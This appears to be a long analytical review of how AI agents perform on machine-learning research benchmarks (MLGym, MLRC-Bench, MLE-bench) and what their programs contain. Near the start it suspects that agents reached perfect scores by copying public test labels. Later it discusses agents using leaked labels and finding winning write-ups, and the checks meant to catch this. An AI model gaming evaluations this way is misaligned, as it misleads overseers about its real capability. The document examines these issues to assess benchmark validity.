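*ρₘ*(*τ*) = (number of tasks with log₁₀ *r* ≤ *τ*) / (number of tasks)

The summary score, AUP, is the area under this curve. On CIFAR-10, GPT-4o's ratio is 0.895/0.733, or 1.22, but this ratio and AUP both depend on how well the best model in the study did. In Cai and colleagues' paper, Qwen3-14B without extra training averages 0.929 in one comparison and 1.082 in another. Training on GPT-5's logs raised the average by 5.7% to 9.1%, depending on model size.

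Raw scores aren't always comparable between experiments either. In language modelling, the losses in the three-run comparison are all between 4.91 and 4.94, worse than the original baseline of 4.673, probably because the hardware or training limits were different.

Some of the other raw scores are suspiciously high. After training, Qwen3-8B had an average CIFAR-10 accuracy of 0.667 over three runs, one of which was invalid and counted as zero. Both valid runs must therefore have scored 100%. The same is true of Qwen3-14B, which scored 73% in its one valid run before training. In captioning, Qwen3-14B's three runs have a mean BLEU of 0.760 and a standard deviation of 0.416, which fits two perfect scores and one of 0.28. A perfect score requires reproducing the human captions word for word, which no ordinary captioning model does. The CIFAR-10 test labels are public, and an agent that copied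 them into its submission would score 100% without any tuning, known method or new algorithm. The scores alone don't prove that this happened, but somebody should read the submitted code before counting these scores as improvements in machine learning.

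## MLRC-Bench: agents' solutions to research competitions

Many of MLGym's baselines were so weak that an agent could easily beat them with known methods. Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem when they chose the competitions for MLRC-Bench. The agents barely improved on the baseline in five of the seven tasks. The larger gains in the other two probably came more from a familiar network design and a very poor baseline than from new algorithms.

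### Selection rules

Zhang and colleagues looked through recent conferences and workshops on machine learning, language processing, data mining and computer vision for problems that require a new method. They excluded problems that someone could solve by exhaustively searching hyperparameters or features, applying a standard algorithm such as XGBoost (a popular program for boosted decision trees), or carefully prompting a language model. The starter code, data and evaluation procedure had to be public.

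The first two conditions are judgements about the problems. Zhang and colleagues don't report running an automatic tuner on the starter code, so it is unclear how much tuning alone would improve the results. The time limits are a firmer obstacle to exhaustive tuning. In most tasks, a solution may run for up to half an hour and the agent has five hours in total, enough for about ten full-length runs. In the meta-learning task, a solution may run for up to three and a half hours, so the agent has time for only one full-length run.

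### Results

The five models in the main comparison date from 2024 and January 2025. They all used MLAB, a general-purpose scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and actions such as editing a file or running a script. Each model had eight attempts at each task, and the table gives its best score on the scale from 0 (baseline) to 100 (top human).

| Task | What the entrant has to do | Gemini | Best of the five models |
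|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall prediction | Turn satellite images into rain maps for the coming hours | 43.1 | 47.5 (GPT-4o) |
| Backdoor trigger recovery | Find hidden phrases that make a language model write malicious code | 12.9 | 39.9 (Claude) |
| Machine unlearning | Remove the influence of some training images from a network | 5.6 | 6.2 (Llama) |
| LLM merging | Combine specialised language models into one generalist | 5.0 | 5.0 (Gemini, Claude) |
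| Next product recommendation | Predict which product a shopper will choose next | 0.1 | 3.0 (Claude) |
| Temporal action localisation | Mark when each action in a video starts and ends | −0.5 | 0.8 (Claude) |
| Cross-domain meta-learning | Learn new image classes from a few examples | −1.1 | −1.1 (Gemini) |

Gemini-exp-1206, an experimental model that Google later renamed Gemini 2.0 Pro, did best overall, closing an average of 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human across the seven tasks. The rainfall and backdoor recovery tasks accounted for 86% of that average. On the other five tasks, Gemini closed only 1.8% of the gap on average.

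Some agents may not have submitted a method of their own. On meta-learning, the other four models all scored −4.9, and so did GPT-4o in two further trials in which it was given ideas. Six different methods would be unlikely to get the same score, so the agents more likely submitted the same program, perhaps one that came with the starter code.

A reimplementation of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark in Inspect Evals, a collection of evaluations on a UK government site, supports this suspicion. Its developer found that when a run produced results, they often came from the baseline method. GPT-4o's best results were below the baseline on five of the six tasks that still worked, and it scored −0.3 on the backdoor task, compared with 10.4 in the original. Scores could be lower in the reimplementation because it evaluates the last method the agent ran instead of the one that did best in development,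 and because the developer may have made fewer than eight attempts.

### Rainfall and backdoor triggers

In the rainfall task, the program receives four satellite images covering one hour and must produce 32 rain maps. The maps' pixels are about 2 km wide, compared with about 12 km for the satellite images. Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4o did well because similar solutions, such as variants of U-Net, are readily available online. U-Net is a neural network introduced in 2015 to outline structures in biomedical images. It shrinks an image in stages to capture large patterns, then enlarges it while copying in fine detail from the shrinking stages. This design suits tasks that turn images into other images.

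If this explanation is right, most of the gain came from a standard component. The paper doesn't print the program, but the other scores fit the explanation. All five models closed at least 14% of the gap on this task, as one would expect if the useful method was well known. Agents also had twice the usual time and steps here, because the baseline takes longer to train. Even so, GPT-4o only doubled the baseline's score, while the top human more than tripled it.

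The backdoor task uses a code-writing language model with planted trigger phrases, each of which makes the model produce a particular piece of malicious code. Entrants see the malicious code and have to recover the phrase in at most ten tokens. The baseline, GCG, is a published method that searches for a phrase by swapping tokens, guided by gradients. Zhang and colleagues describe its guesses on this task as essentially random.

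Claude scored about 3.5 times as high as this weak baseline, and the top human scored about 7.2 times as high. Zhang and colleagues measured Claude's solution as slow and complicated, so it probably did more than change GCG's settings. Without the code, it isn't possible to tell whether Claude invented a method or picked a known one that suited the problem better.

### Two failed programs

Zhang and colleagues print two of the agents' programs in an appendix, both failures. The first, by o3-mini, is for the merging task, in which the agent has two expert models with the same architecture. The baseline averages their weights, so a weight that is *a* in one expert and *b* in the other becomes (*a* + *b*)/2 in the merged model. o3-mini took the median instead and scored 0.7% below the baseline.

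Zhang and colleagues suggest that a median is less stable than a mean when there are few models to merge. That can't explain the result with two models, because the usual median of two numbers is their mean. A more likely cause is the function that the program calls. For an even number of values, PyTorch's *torch.median* returns the lower of the two middle ones, so with two experts it always returns the smaller weight:

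min(*a*, *b*) = (*a* + *b*)/2 − |*a* − *b*|/2

If the two experts' weights are 0.10 and 0.30, the mean is 0.20, but the program stores 0.10. Wherever the experts' weights differ, it stores a value that is half the difference below the mean. The score barely fell, so the two experts' weights were probably close together.

By the definitions used so far, o3-mini's idea is a standard component, because the median is a textbook alternative to the mean. The program has no settings to tune, and it combines the models' weights rather than their predictions, so it isn't ensembling. Taking the smaller of each pair is an odd way to merge models, but o3-mini did it by accident. The program's comments describe a robust median, so somebody who classified it from them wouldn't notice that it takes the smaller value.

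The other program is Claude's solution for machine unlearning. Entrants receive a network that estimates a person's age group from a photograph. They have to make it resemble a network that never saw certain images, the forget set, while keeping its accuracy on the remaining images, the retain set. Leaving aside momentum and weight decay, Claude's program has two phases:

1. It makes two passes over the forget set with the sign of the gradient flipped, *w* ← *w* + 0.0001 *g*_forget, which raises the loss on those images.
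2. It makes five passes over the retain set in the normal direction, *w* ← *w* − *η* *g*_retain, with *η* starting at 0.01.

Claude scored about 0.025, far below the baseline. Inspect Evals' page on Zhang and colleagues' benchmark lists scores of 0.061 for the baseline and 0.098 for the top human. On a scale where the baseline is 0 and the top human is 100, Claude's score is −94.7. This task reduced Claude's average over all seven tasks to −5.2. Its average over the other six was 9.7, almost the same as Gemini's 9.9.

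Zhang and colleagues suspect that the two phases worked against each other. They suggest pursuing both aims in every step, for example with *w* ← *w* − *η*(*g*_retain − *λ* *g*_forget), where *λ* sets the weight on forgetting, but they didn't test this. Poor tuning is another plausible explanation. Agents develop their unlearning methods on CIFAR-10, but the final test uses faces, so the numbers of passes and the two learning rates may have suited CIFAR-10 but not the faces. In at least one of its eight runs, Claude beat the baseline on CIFAR-10 and then fell below it on the faces. If that run used the printed program, separate phases can't be the whole problem, because they would probably have hurt on CIFAR-10 too.

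Claude's program simply combines two established unlearning techniques, gradient ascent on the forget set and further training on the retain set. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) report in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* that nearly 1,200 teams took part in the human competition and that the top entries surpassed existing algorithms. But two programs, picked from several hundred runs to illustrate failure, can't show what agents usually submitted.

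### Growth in runtime and code length

MLRC-Bench saves a snapshot of the code after every change, along with the development score whenever the agent runs that version. Zhang and colleagues used the snapshots to track performance, runtime and the number of executable lines during an attempt. Performance improved gradually for GPT-4o and Claude but levelled off after a few versions for the other three models. Runtime and code length kept rising without a proportional gain in performance, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents tend to over-refine their solutions.

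The longer code suggests that agents weren't only tuning, since lowering a learning rate adds no lines, while a new network or an extra training phase adds many. Runtime is harder to interpret because more passes over the data (tuning), a larger standard network and ensembling all increase it. Neither code length nor runtime distinguishes new methods from known ones.

The snapshots pair versions of the code with scores, so a researcher could label each change as tuning, a standard component, ensembling or a new algorithm, and add up the rises in development score for each category. Zhang and colleagues didn't attempt this more direct analysis. It would give a first estimate of each category's share of the gain, though the shares would depend on the order in which the agent made the changes.

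The average curves may also reflect fewer useful snapshots than they suggest. The developer of the Inspect Evals version of MLRC-Bench observed that GPT-4o and o3-mini typically submitted right after implementing their first approach. If agents did the same in the original runs, the later parts of the curves describe a minority of attempts.

### Giving the agent an idea

An agent might fail to produce a new algorithm because it lacks good ideas or because it can't turn good ideas into working code. To distinguish between these explanations, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o ideas from leading papers and from the reports of top entrants. In a separate trial, the ideas came from CoI-Agent, an AI system that arranges the literature into chains of related work and proposes a next step.

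| Task | GPT-4o alone | With human ideas | With AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall prediction | 47.5 | 12.3 | 39.4 |
| Backdoor trigger recovery | 10.4 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Machine unlearning | −18.0 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| LLM merging | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Next product recommendation | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Temporal action localisation | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Cross-domain meta-learning | −4.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 |
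| Average | 5.4 | 3.5 | 7.1 |

Human ideas lowered the average from 5.4% to 3.5%, but only because of the rainfall task. Without that task, they raised the average from −1.6% to 2.1%. GPT-4o may have done well on rainfall with a method it had learned in training, and the human idea may have led it to try one that was harder to program. Each score is the best of eight attempts, so luck could also explain part of the difference on any one task.

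Zhang and colleagues also compute pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts closes at least 5% of the gap to the top human. Human ideas raised this probability significantly, and by more than AI ideas did. They could do so despite the lower average because pass@*k* does not depend on how far an attempt exceeds the 5% mark. Rainfall counts as a success with a score of either 47.5 or 12.3, whereas unlearning changes from a failure to a success with human ideas. In the table, GPT-4o passes the mark on two tasks on its own and on three with human ideas.

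The agent's results did not differ significantly whether it used its eight attempts to try four ideas twice each, two ideas four times each or one idea eight times.

GPT-4o probably struggled to implement ideas, since its best score with human ideas was only 12.3. If a lack of ideas were the main obstacle, a winning entrant's idea should have brought it much closer to the winner. According to Inspect Evals' notes on Zhang and colleagues' original version, a second model, o1-mini, edited the scripts, so the trial measures how well the two models together could implement an idea.

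### Errors and stages of work

Gemini also appears to have had trouble with implementation. Zhang and colleagues analysed the logs of 56 Gemini runs, eight for each task. Gemini gave a tool the wrong arguments in 11.5% of all steps. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, read what Gemini did after each error and judged whether it had fixed the problem, tried and failed, or moved on. By these labels, Gemini fixed only 17.2% of the errors from running code.

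The agent never fixed a value, runtime or assertion error. The runtime errors usually involved mismatched array shapes, which are common after changing a network's architecture. An agent that can't fix such errors may have to return to the baseline or make smaller changes, even if its original idea was good.

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o assign each step to one of seven stages, on every task except rainfall. Gemini spent very few steps analysing the problem and generating ideas. Only some runs reached "experimental refinement", the stage that includes tuning, and many moved on to submission quickly. This is some evidence that Gemini spent little effort on tuning, in contrast to Nathani and colleagues' conclusion about the agents in MLGym. But the refinement stage also includes trying alternative methods, and the implementation stage covers any new code, whether a new loss function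 or a well-known network. The stages therefore can't be converted into count shares.

A third scheme places each run on one of eight levels according to its score. No agent got above level 6, which covers runs that close 5% to 50% of the gap to the top human. None of the three schemes records what kind of change an agent made. Zhang and colleagues had the model o1 rate how innovative each solution was, but the ratings had almost no correlation with performance (−0.06).

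### Results since 2025

Newer models seem to have no published MLRC-Bench scores. In August 2025, the score files on Zhang and colleagues' leaderboard were already three months old. A Stanford site that republishes their results still listed seven entries in June 2026, with averages that match those of the five models and two idea trials in the original paper. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey from October, still describes the benchmark as having seven competitions.

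Newer agents might do much better on these tasks, but their scores would be harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that language models were unlikely to have seen the winning code in training, because many teams publish only a report. But a detailed report can be enough to reproduce a method, and newer models are more likely to have trained on these reports. If they have, a method that won in 2023 would be a standard component for them, as Muon is now.

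## What agents' Kaggle programs contain on MLE-bench

Zhang and colleagues tried to exclude competitions that a standard method could win. Chan and colleagues had no such rule for MLE-bench, because they wanted to test the everyday skills of machine learning engineers. They also don't supply a baseline program, so the agent writes everything itself. Researchers therefore can't measure how much each kind of change improved on a baseline, and have looked at what the programs contain. They have found mostly boosted trees, well-known neural networks and, towards the end of long runs, ensembling. None of the medals they describe in detail depended on a new algorithm.

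### How an agent earns a medal

Chan and colleagues started with 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions. They excluded the community-run ones, which Kaggle vets less strictly, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They kept 75, of which 22 are rated low complexity because an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting training time. Another 38 would take two to ten hours, and 15 would take longer. The 22 low-complexity competitions make up MLE-bench Lite, and researchers with little computing power often run only those.

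Kaggle often keeps the test labels secret even after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues cut a new test set from the public training data, usually a tenth of it. Medals depend on the agent's place on the private leaderboard, Kaggle's final ranking, and follow Kaggle's own thresholds:

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
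| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams plus 0.2% |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams plus 0.2% |

MLE-bench's main score is the percentage of attempts that earn at least a bronze medal. A perfect score would be extraordinary for a person, since only nine people have ever won medals in 75 Kaggle competitions. Winning a single bronze is much more common, since a competition with 3,000 teams awards medals to 300 of them.

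### Copying and memorised solutions

Kaggle winners often publish their code or explain their approach in the competition's forum, and language models may have trained on both. If an agent remembers a winning solution, its medal is weaker evidence of its ability, and its program may look inventive even though the idea came from someone else.

Agents may not look up solutions online, and their predictions must come from a trained model rather than from the language model's own knowledge. GPT-4o checks the run logs for violations. Dolos, a plagiarism detector, compares each program with 50 of the top public notebooks from the same competition, and any program more than 60% similar to one of them is disqualified. Chan and colleagues found no plagiarism among the medal-winning submissions and no violations in the logs.

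Dolos compares code, so it would miss a strategy that the agent remembered and wrote out afresh. To look for this, Chan and colleagues measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with a text of *n* tokens by averaging the probability it gave to each token *xᵢ*, given the tokens before it:

familiarity = (1/*n*) Σ *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁)

MLE-bench measured GPT-4o's familiarity with each competition as an average over the competition's main page and its five most popular forum posts, which are typically by winners. GPT-4o did no better on the competitions it was most familiar with. Rewriting all 75 task descriptions to disguise where the tasks came from hardly changed its medal rate (8.5% with the original descriptions, 8.4% with the new ones).

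These results are reassuring about GPT-4o, but it is weak by current standards, and Chan and colleagues make no guarantees about later models. In early experiments, GPT-4's base model could already reproduce several rows of Kaggle's well-known Titanic passenger dataset. Newer models' training data could also include more of the winners' posts.

### From 17% to over 60%

The best medal rate more than tripled in 15 months. These entries led Chan and colleagues' public leaderboard when they appeared, leaving out agents known to have used leaked test labels:

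| Date | Agent | Language model | Medal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 17.1 |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 31.6 |
| November 2025 | Thesis | GPT-5-Codex | 48.4 |
| December 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.6 |
| January 2026 | PiEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 61.3 |

In February 2026, a scaffold called MLEvolve matched PiEvolve's 61.3% in half the running time. Both the language models and the scaffolds changed over this period, so the table can't show which mattered more. One pair of entries uses the same model, o1-preview, and in that pair the newer scaffold, R&D-Agent, reached 22.4%, about five points more than AIDE.

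Another agent, Disarray, has a higher rate of 77.8%, but its developers acknowledge that it used leaked labels. Chan and colleagues list four tasks in which the files given to the agent reveal the answers. In a gesture-recognition task, for example, the test files contain the correct labels. These four tasks can add at most 5.3 percentage points to a score over 75 tasks, so the documented leaks alone don't explain Disarray's 16-point lead. Chan and colleagues postponed fixing the tasks to avoid invalidating earlier entries, and planned to replace the leaderboard once the fixes were made.

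By October 2026, the leaderboard had stopped accepting new entries. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives concern about fairness as one reason. Some agents search the web while they work and could find the winning write-up of the competition they are attempting. Others draw on a library of advice compiled from Kaggle, which may include the same write-up or a later edition of the same competition. An agent can also carry lessons from one benchmark task to the next. Each practice could raise the medal rate by giving agents better access to known solutions.

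Researchers have since had to make their own comparisons. *Praxist* (2026) reports results for all 75 tasks, graded on the researchers' own hardware, and does not compare them with the public leaderboard, whose entrants had run their agents under different conditions. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, used 30 of the tasks and repaired four that leaked answers or lacked necessary data. Their simple scaffold, Malena, earned medals in 62.5% of these competitions with the open-weight model GLM 5.2, while the best of the more elaborate scaffolds they tested reached 47.1% with the same model. The 62.5% isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard's 61.3%, because the 30 tasks have a different mix of difficulties.

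### A census of final programs

MLE-bench's grader does not need an agent's code, but Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) examined the programs in *Diversity over Scale* and counted the kinds of model in them. They were testing whether several small language models could together do the work of a large one. They call the group of language models that writes a program an "ensemble", which is different from ensembling within the program.

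The team consists of five models with 8 to 12 billion parameters each. In every round, all five rewrite the best program so far, and the best new version replaces it if it scores higher. Nananukul and Kejriwal ran the team for 200 rounds on each of the 22 Lite competitions. They also ran each small model alone, along with two larger ones, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.5 122B. All eight runs on a competition began from the same program, usually one written by one of the small models.

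To count the model families in each final program, Nananukul and Kejriwal first removed comments, documentation and import statements. A program that loads XGBoost but never trains it therefore doesn't count as using boosted trees. The results were as follows:

| | Small models alone | Team of five | Large models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final programs | 110 | 22 | 44 |
| Model families per program | 0.97 | 1.14 | 1.48 |
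| Programs unchanged from the start (%) | 30 | 0 | 18 |
| Median length (characters) | 5,846 | 6,822 | 7,522 |

The starting programs averaged 0.82 model families. The average is below one because some programs contain no recognised model. For example, the starting program for predicting New York taxi fares only copies the sample submission. In two of the three groups, 18% and 36% of programs contained two or more families.

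The most common change was a shift towards boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Boosted trees appeared in 32% of the starting programs, 45% of the team's final programs and 75% of the large models' final programs. They are a standard component, and agents usually run them with XGBoost or LightGBM, two similar programs.

The experiment's limits favoured boosted trees. Every program had to finish within 300 seconds on one processor core, with no GPU and no network connection for downloading pretrained weights. With a GPU and 24 hours, an agent would probably use neural networks for most of the image and text tasks, so the 75% is a poor guide to what the leaderboard's top agents submit. Most of these programs also won no medals. The team earned four in 22 competitions, and Qwen 3.5 122B earned six.

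### The programs that won medals

Nananukul and Kejriwal describe in detail the programs that won three of Qwen 3.5 122B's four gold medals. All three train LightGBM on hand-made features. One detects cancer in images of tissue, a task for which most engineers would choose a convolutional network. It shrinks each image to 32 × 32 pixels, then computes histograms of its colours and brightness, measures of its edges, and statistics for each cell of a 4 × 4 grid. LightGBM classifies the image from these numbers. The program scored an AUC of 0.985, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

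In the second competition, entrants remove stains and creases from scanned pages. Qwen's program describes every pixel with 23 numbers, such as the brightness of its neighbours and the output of several standard filters, and LightGBM uses them to predict the clean pixel. The third competition uses tabular data about forest land, to which Qwen added 15 features, such as ratios of distances to water and roads. Chan and colleagues warn that the median and top scores in this competition are very close, so a small improvement can earn an average entry a gold medal.

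The team's entry for the scanned pages looks more like a home-made algorithm. It reduces each 3 × 3 square of pixels to a pattern of dark, medium and light, looks up the pattern in a table built from the training pages, and fills in the average clean value. A count of model families could easily leave it out because it uses no standard model. The entry won no medal, and its error was about four times that of Qwen's LightGBM program.

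Another simple method did win a silver medal. In a competition to write out text as it would be spoken ("1995" as "nineteen ninety-five"), the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model working alone wrote a program that stores examples. For each word, the program looks up the spoken form that was most common in the examples when the word had the same two neighbours. If there is none, it looks for the word with the same next neighbour, and then for the word alone. Language researchers have used this technique, called back-off, for decades.

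In two competitions, the shared starting program earned a medal before any search began. One of them, on detecting insults in comments, had 50 teams, so the top five places earned gold. All eight runs won gold there, including some that barely improved on the starting program.

### The architectures agents plan

Agents with GPUs choose from a wider range of models. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) studied 11,000 runs, totalling 264,000 GPU hours, by agents using six language models on all 75 tasks. They examined the plans for up to the first five programs in each run and recorded the architecture that the agent intended to train.

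The scaffold strongly affected these plans. On the Lite tasks, AIDE with OpenAI's o3 planned boosted trees and convolutional networks 35% of the time each, and logistic regression 14%. AIRA-greedy, another scaffold using o3, planned convolutional networks 21% of the time, transformers (the architecture behind language models) 17%, boosted trees 16% and hybrids of several approaches 13%. It explicitly planned an ensemble in 6% of cases. The most common specific models, all published designs, were EfficientNet and LightGBM, followed by ConvNeXt and the vision transformer.

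Audran-Reiss and colleagues measured variety with Shannon entropy. If a fraction *pᵢ* of an agent's plans use architecture *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

An agent that always plans the same architecture has an entropy of 0, while one that divides its plans equally among eight architectures has an entropy of 3, and among sixteen, 4. Agents with higher entropy tended to have higher medal rates (a correlation of 0.57).

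The correlation could reflect the quality of the language models. In the plot, o3 and OpenAI's two open-weight models form one cluster, with high variety and many medals, and the three weaker models form another. A strong model may propose more architectures and also write better code, without the first causing the second.

Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore changed the variety directly. They ran DeepSeek R1 with two scaffolds on the 22 Lite tasks, ten times each. The scaffolds' prompts normally include instructions to vary the approach, descriptions of the agent's earlier plans, and requests for a simple first program, two of moderate complexity and two advanced ones. In the low-variety version, the researchers removed the requests for variety and for different levels of complexity, then told the agent to propose ideas similar to its earlier ones. The agents performed worse, both in medals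 and on other measures.

This is better evidence that variety helps, although the low-variety agents were also no longer told to attempt advanced programs, which could explain some of the drop. The variety is among known models, so an agent can gain from it without inventing anything. If each of five different architectures has an independent 20% chance of suiting a dataset, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With five versions of the same architecture, the chance would be closer to 20%.

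In one run, for a competition on toxic comments, o3 described known methods as a fresh idea. It planned to add two "proven" techniques that its earlier programs in that run hadn't used. One drops random parts of the network in several ways at once and averages the results, and the other trains on slightly distorted inputs. The language model o3 trained, DeBERTa-v3, came out in 2021, three years after the competition ended, so the human entrants couldn't have used it.

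### How the mix changes during a run

The census covers the end of a run and the study of plans covers the beginning, while Brilliantov and colleagues followed the mix of techniques throughout. They used runs with GLM 5.2 and another open-weight model, Kimi K3, labelling the techniques in successive versions of each program and giving more weight to recent additions.

Malena at first divided its work fairly evenly among data preparation, feature design, architecture and training. Later, ensembling, choosing among models and adjusting the finished predictions each took up a growing share of its work until the end of the run. Malena sometimes used pseudo-labelling, a technique popular on Kaggle in which a model labels new data and then trains on its own labels. MLEvolve, whose search follows a fixed structure, hardly changed its mix of work after the first tenth of the run.

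Brilliantov and colleagues also observe that Malena usually settles on one general pipeline and spends the rest of the run improving it. They liken this to "hyperparameter search, but over code patches rather than parameter values". Searching over patches is broader than tuning as defined earlier, since a patch can replace a loss function or add a second model. But their observation fits Nathani and colleagues' impression that agents mostly refine what they have.

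Malena and MLEvolve also used rarer techniques than the other methods compared. Brilliantov and colleagues call a technique rare if few of the other groups of runs used it on the same task. A rare technique can still be old, so the result shows that agents look beyond the most popular techniques but doesn't show that they invent new ones.

### What human winners use

Human winners have long relied on the same components. Of the 29 winning solutions that Kaggle's blog published in 2015, 17 used XGBoost, according to its creators. Eight of the 17 used no other model, and most of the rest combined it with neural networks. Since then, winners of image and text competitions have generally started from pretrained networks and averaged several of them, so the 2015 count doesn't show how common any of these methods is now.

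Jin and colleagues gathered notebooks and write-ups by gold-medal teams from 160 competitions held since 2020, and used a language model to extract the decisions that distinguished the winning solutions in 148 of them. Their published examples are about handling data. In a contest to forecast how many small businesses each US county would have per resident, one lesson was to recalculate past rates with the population figures that would apply at forecast time, because otherwise a revised population estimate looks like a change in business activity. Another was to use outside statistics only from the date they were published.

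These examples may understate how inventive winners are. Jin and colleagues wanted advice that agents could reuse on other tasks, so they had the language model leave out complete solutions tailored to one competition. This could easily have excluded an algorithm devised for a single dataset.

### Whether a medal has ever required a new algorithm

A medal would require a new algorithm only if every known method fell short of the bronze threshold, which is unlikely in a large competition. When 300 of 3,000 teams finish above that threshold, they almost certainly did not all invent new methods, and many will have used variations on the same public notebooks. Only 16 of the 3,000 teams win gold, so an original idea could determine which teams do.

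Agents are even less likely than the original competitors to need a new algorithm, because they compete against scores from years ago with models published since. Chan and colleagues reported in 2024 that agents did well on competitions that well-known approaches could solve, but had more trouble with debugging and recovering from mistakes.

A need for new methods is more likely to be found in the competitions that agents still fail. MLEvolve wins medals in 80% of the low-complexity competitions but only 42% of the high-complexity ones. However, Chan and colleagues rated complexity by how long an engineer would need to build a sensible solution, so agents may fail the high-complexity competitions because the work is long rather than because it requires a new idea.

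A new algorithm could also have gone unnoticed. PiEvolve and Disarray are among the many leaderboard entries without public source code, and nobody seems to have checked all the medal-winning programs for new methods. Researchers have described only a small sample of the programs, chosen for their high scores rather than to be representative.

### Components and their contributions

A census of components doesn't show whether each one improved the score. The team's program for the cancer images started with LightGBM trained on grey pixels and ended with LightGBM, so a count of model families shows no change. But the program's AUC rose from 0.865 to 0.957. For about the first twenty rounds, the language models tuned LightGBM. Then one of them replaced the pixels with colour statistics, which produced the largest improvement of the run.

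Counting families also misses much of the ensembling. The same program trains LightGBM on five different portions of the data and averages the five predictions, which is ensembling with only one family. But a program may also use one family to prepare features for another, in which case it contains two families and averages nothing.

Nananukul and Kejriwal report what share of the new best scores each language model in their team produced and what share of the total improvement those new bests accounted for. The two shares can differ widely. Mistral's Ministral 8B wrote 8% of the programs that set a new best, and these accounted for 21% of the improvement, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B wrote 25% and accounted for only 12%. In several of the runs they describe, Ministral made a large change and Llama then tuned the result. If tuning edits are generally more numerous and smaller than changes of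 method, counting new bests will exaggerate how much tuning contributes.

The rise of ensembling late in a run can be misread in the same way. In Brilliantov and colleagues' 24-hour runs, average scores climbed quickly and levelled off after five to ten hours, while the share of ensembling kept growing to the end. The late work may have added little to the average score, though a small gain can lift an entry over a medal threshold.

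## What changes when one ingredient is removed or added on Kaggle tasks

Researchers can measure how much a component raises an agent's score by running the agent with and without it, which is called an ablation. In experiments on Kaggle tasks, ensembling accounted for about a third of one scaffold's lead over AIDE, and written advice about established practice more than doubled another agent's score. Most of these experiments change the scaffold rather than the program it produces, so they give only indirect evidence about tuning and new algorithms.

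### Why averaging models helps

Suppose *m* models make errors with the same variance *s*, and the errors of any two models have correlation *r*. Averaging the predictions also averages the errors, and the variance of the averaged error is

(1/*m*²) [*ms* + *m*(*m* − 1)*rs*] = *rs* + (1 − *r*)*s*/*m*

The bracket adds up the models' variances and the covariances between them. With *s* = 1, *r* = 0.6 and *m* = 5, the result is 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68, so averaging removes about a third of the variance. Adding more models can't reduce the variance below 0.6, because they all share that part of the error. If the correlation is 0.9, averaging five models only reduces the variance to 0.92. An agent therefore gains more from averaging models that make different mistakes than from averaging near-copies.

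The formula applies only when the models are equally accurate. If one has an error variance of 1 and the other 2, again with a correlation of 0.6, their plain average has a variance of 1.17, which is worse than the better model alone. Even the best weights, about 88% and 12%, only reduce it to 0.98. Agents therefore have to decide which models to combine and how.

### MLE-STAR with and without ensembling

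Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-STAR*, let the agent make this decision itself. Their scaffold works in three stages:

1. The agent searches the web for four models suited to the task and tries each one. It starts from the best and averages in the others for as long as the validation score improves.
2. The agent writes a script that disables or alters parts of the program, such as the feature preparation, and runs it to see which block of code affects the score most. It then tries four ways of rewriting that block alone and keeps the best one if it improves the program. It goes through this stage four times and is encouraged to choose different blocks.
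3. The agent takes two programs from parallel runs and spends five rounds trying ways to combine them.

The second-stage test measures how much the score would fall without a block, which can differ from how much a better block would raise it. For example, the features may be essential but already as good as they can be. Nam and colleagues found that the early rewrites helped most and credit the choice of blocks, but easy improvements tend to come first in any search, so the same pattern could appear without a good choice of blocks.

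They ran several versions with Gemini 2.0 Flash, three times on each of the 22 Lite competitions. The medal counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Version | Any medal (%) | Gold (%) | Medals in 66 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 25.8 | 12.1 | 17 |
| MLE-STAR, no ensembling stage | 37.9 | 25.8 | 25 |
| MLE-STAR, best single candidate | 42.4 | 28.8 | 28 |
| MLE-STAR, simple averaging | 43.9 | 25.8 | 29 |
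| MLE-STAR, agent-designed ensembling | 43.9 | 30.3 | 29 |

The full system won 12 more medals than AIDE. Without the ensembling stage, it still won eight more and kept three quarters of its lead in gold medals. The other four medals weren't all due to ensembling, because picking the candidate with the best validation score won three of them without combining any candidates. The agent's own ensemble designs won three more golds than simple averaging, but no more medals overall.

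The version without the third stage still uses ensembling, since the agent already averages models in the first stage. Nam and colleagues didn't test the system without any averaging.

The MLE-STAR paper also didn't test the agent without web search alone or without targeted rewriting alone, so the source of the other eight medals is uncertain. Part of the explanation may be that 95.5% of MLE-STAR's runs produced a valid submission, compared with 78.8% of AIDE's. Newer models may also have helped. For image classification, AIDE mostly used ResNet, while MLE-STAR mostly used EfficientNet and vision transformers and won medals in 37% of attempts, compared with AIDE's 26%. In a competition on the properties of materials, the agent had ignored files describing atomic structure, and making it use them cut the error from 0.0591 to 0.0559.

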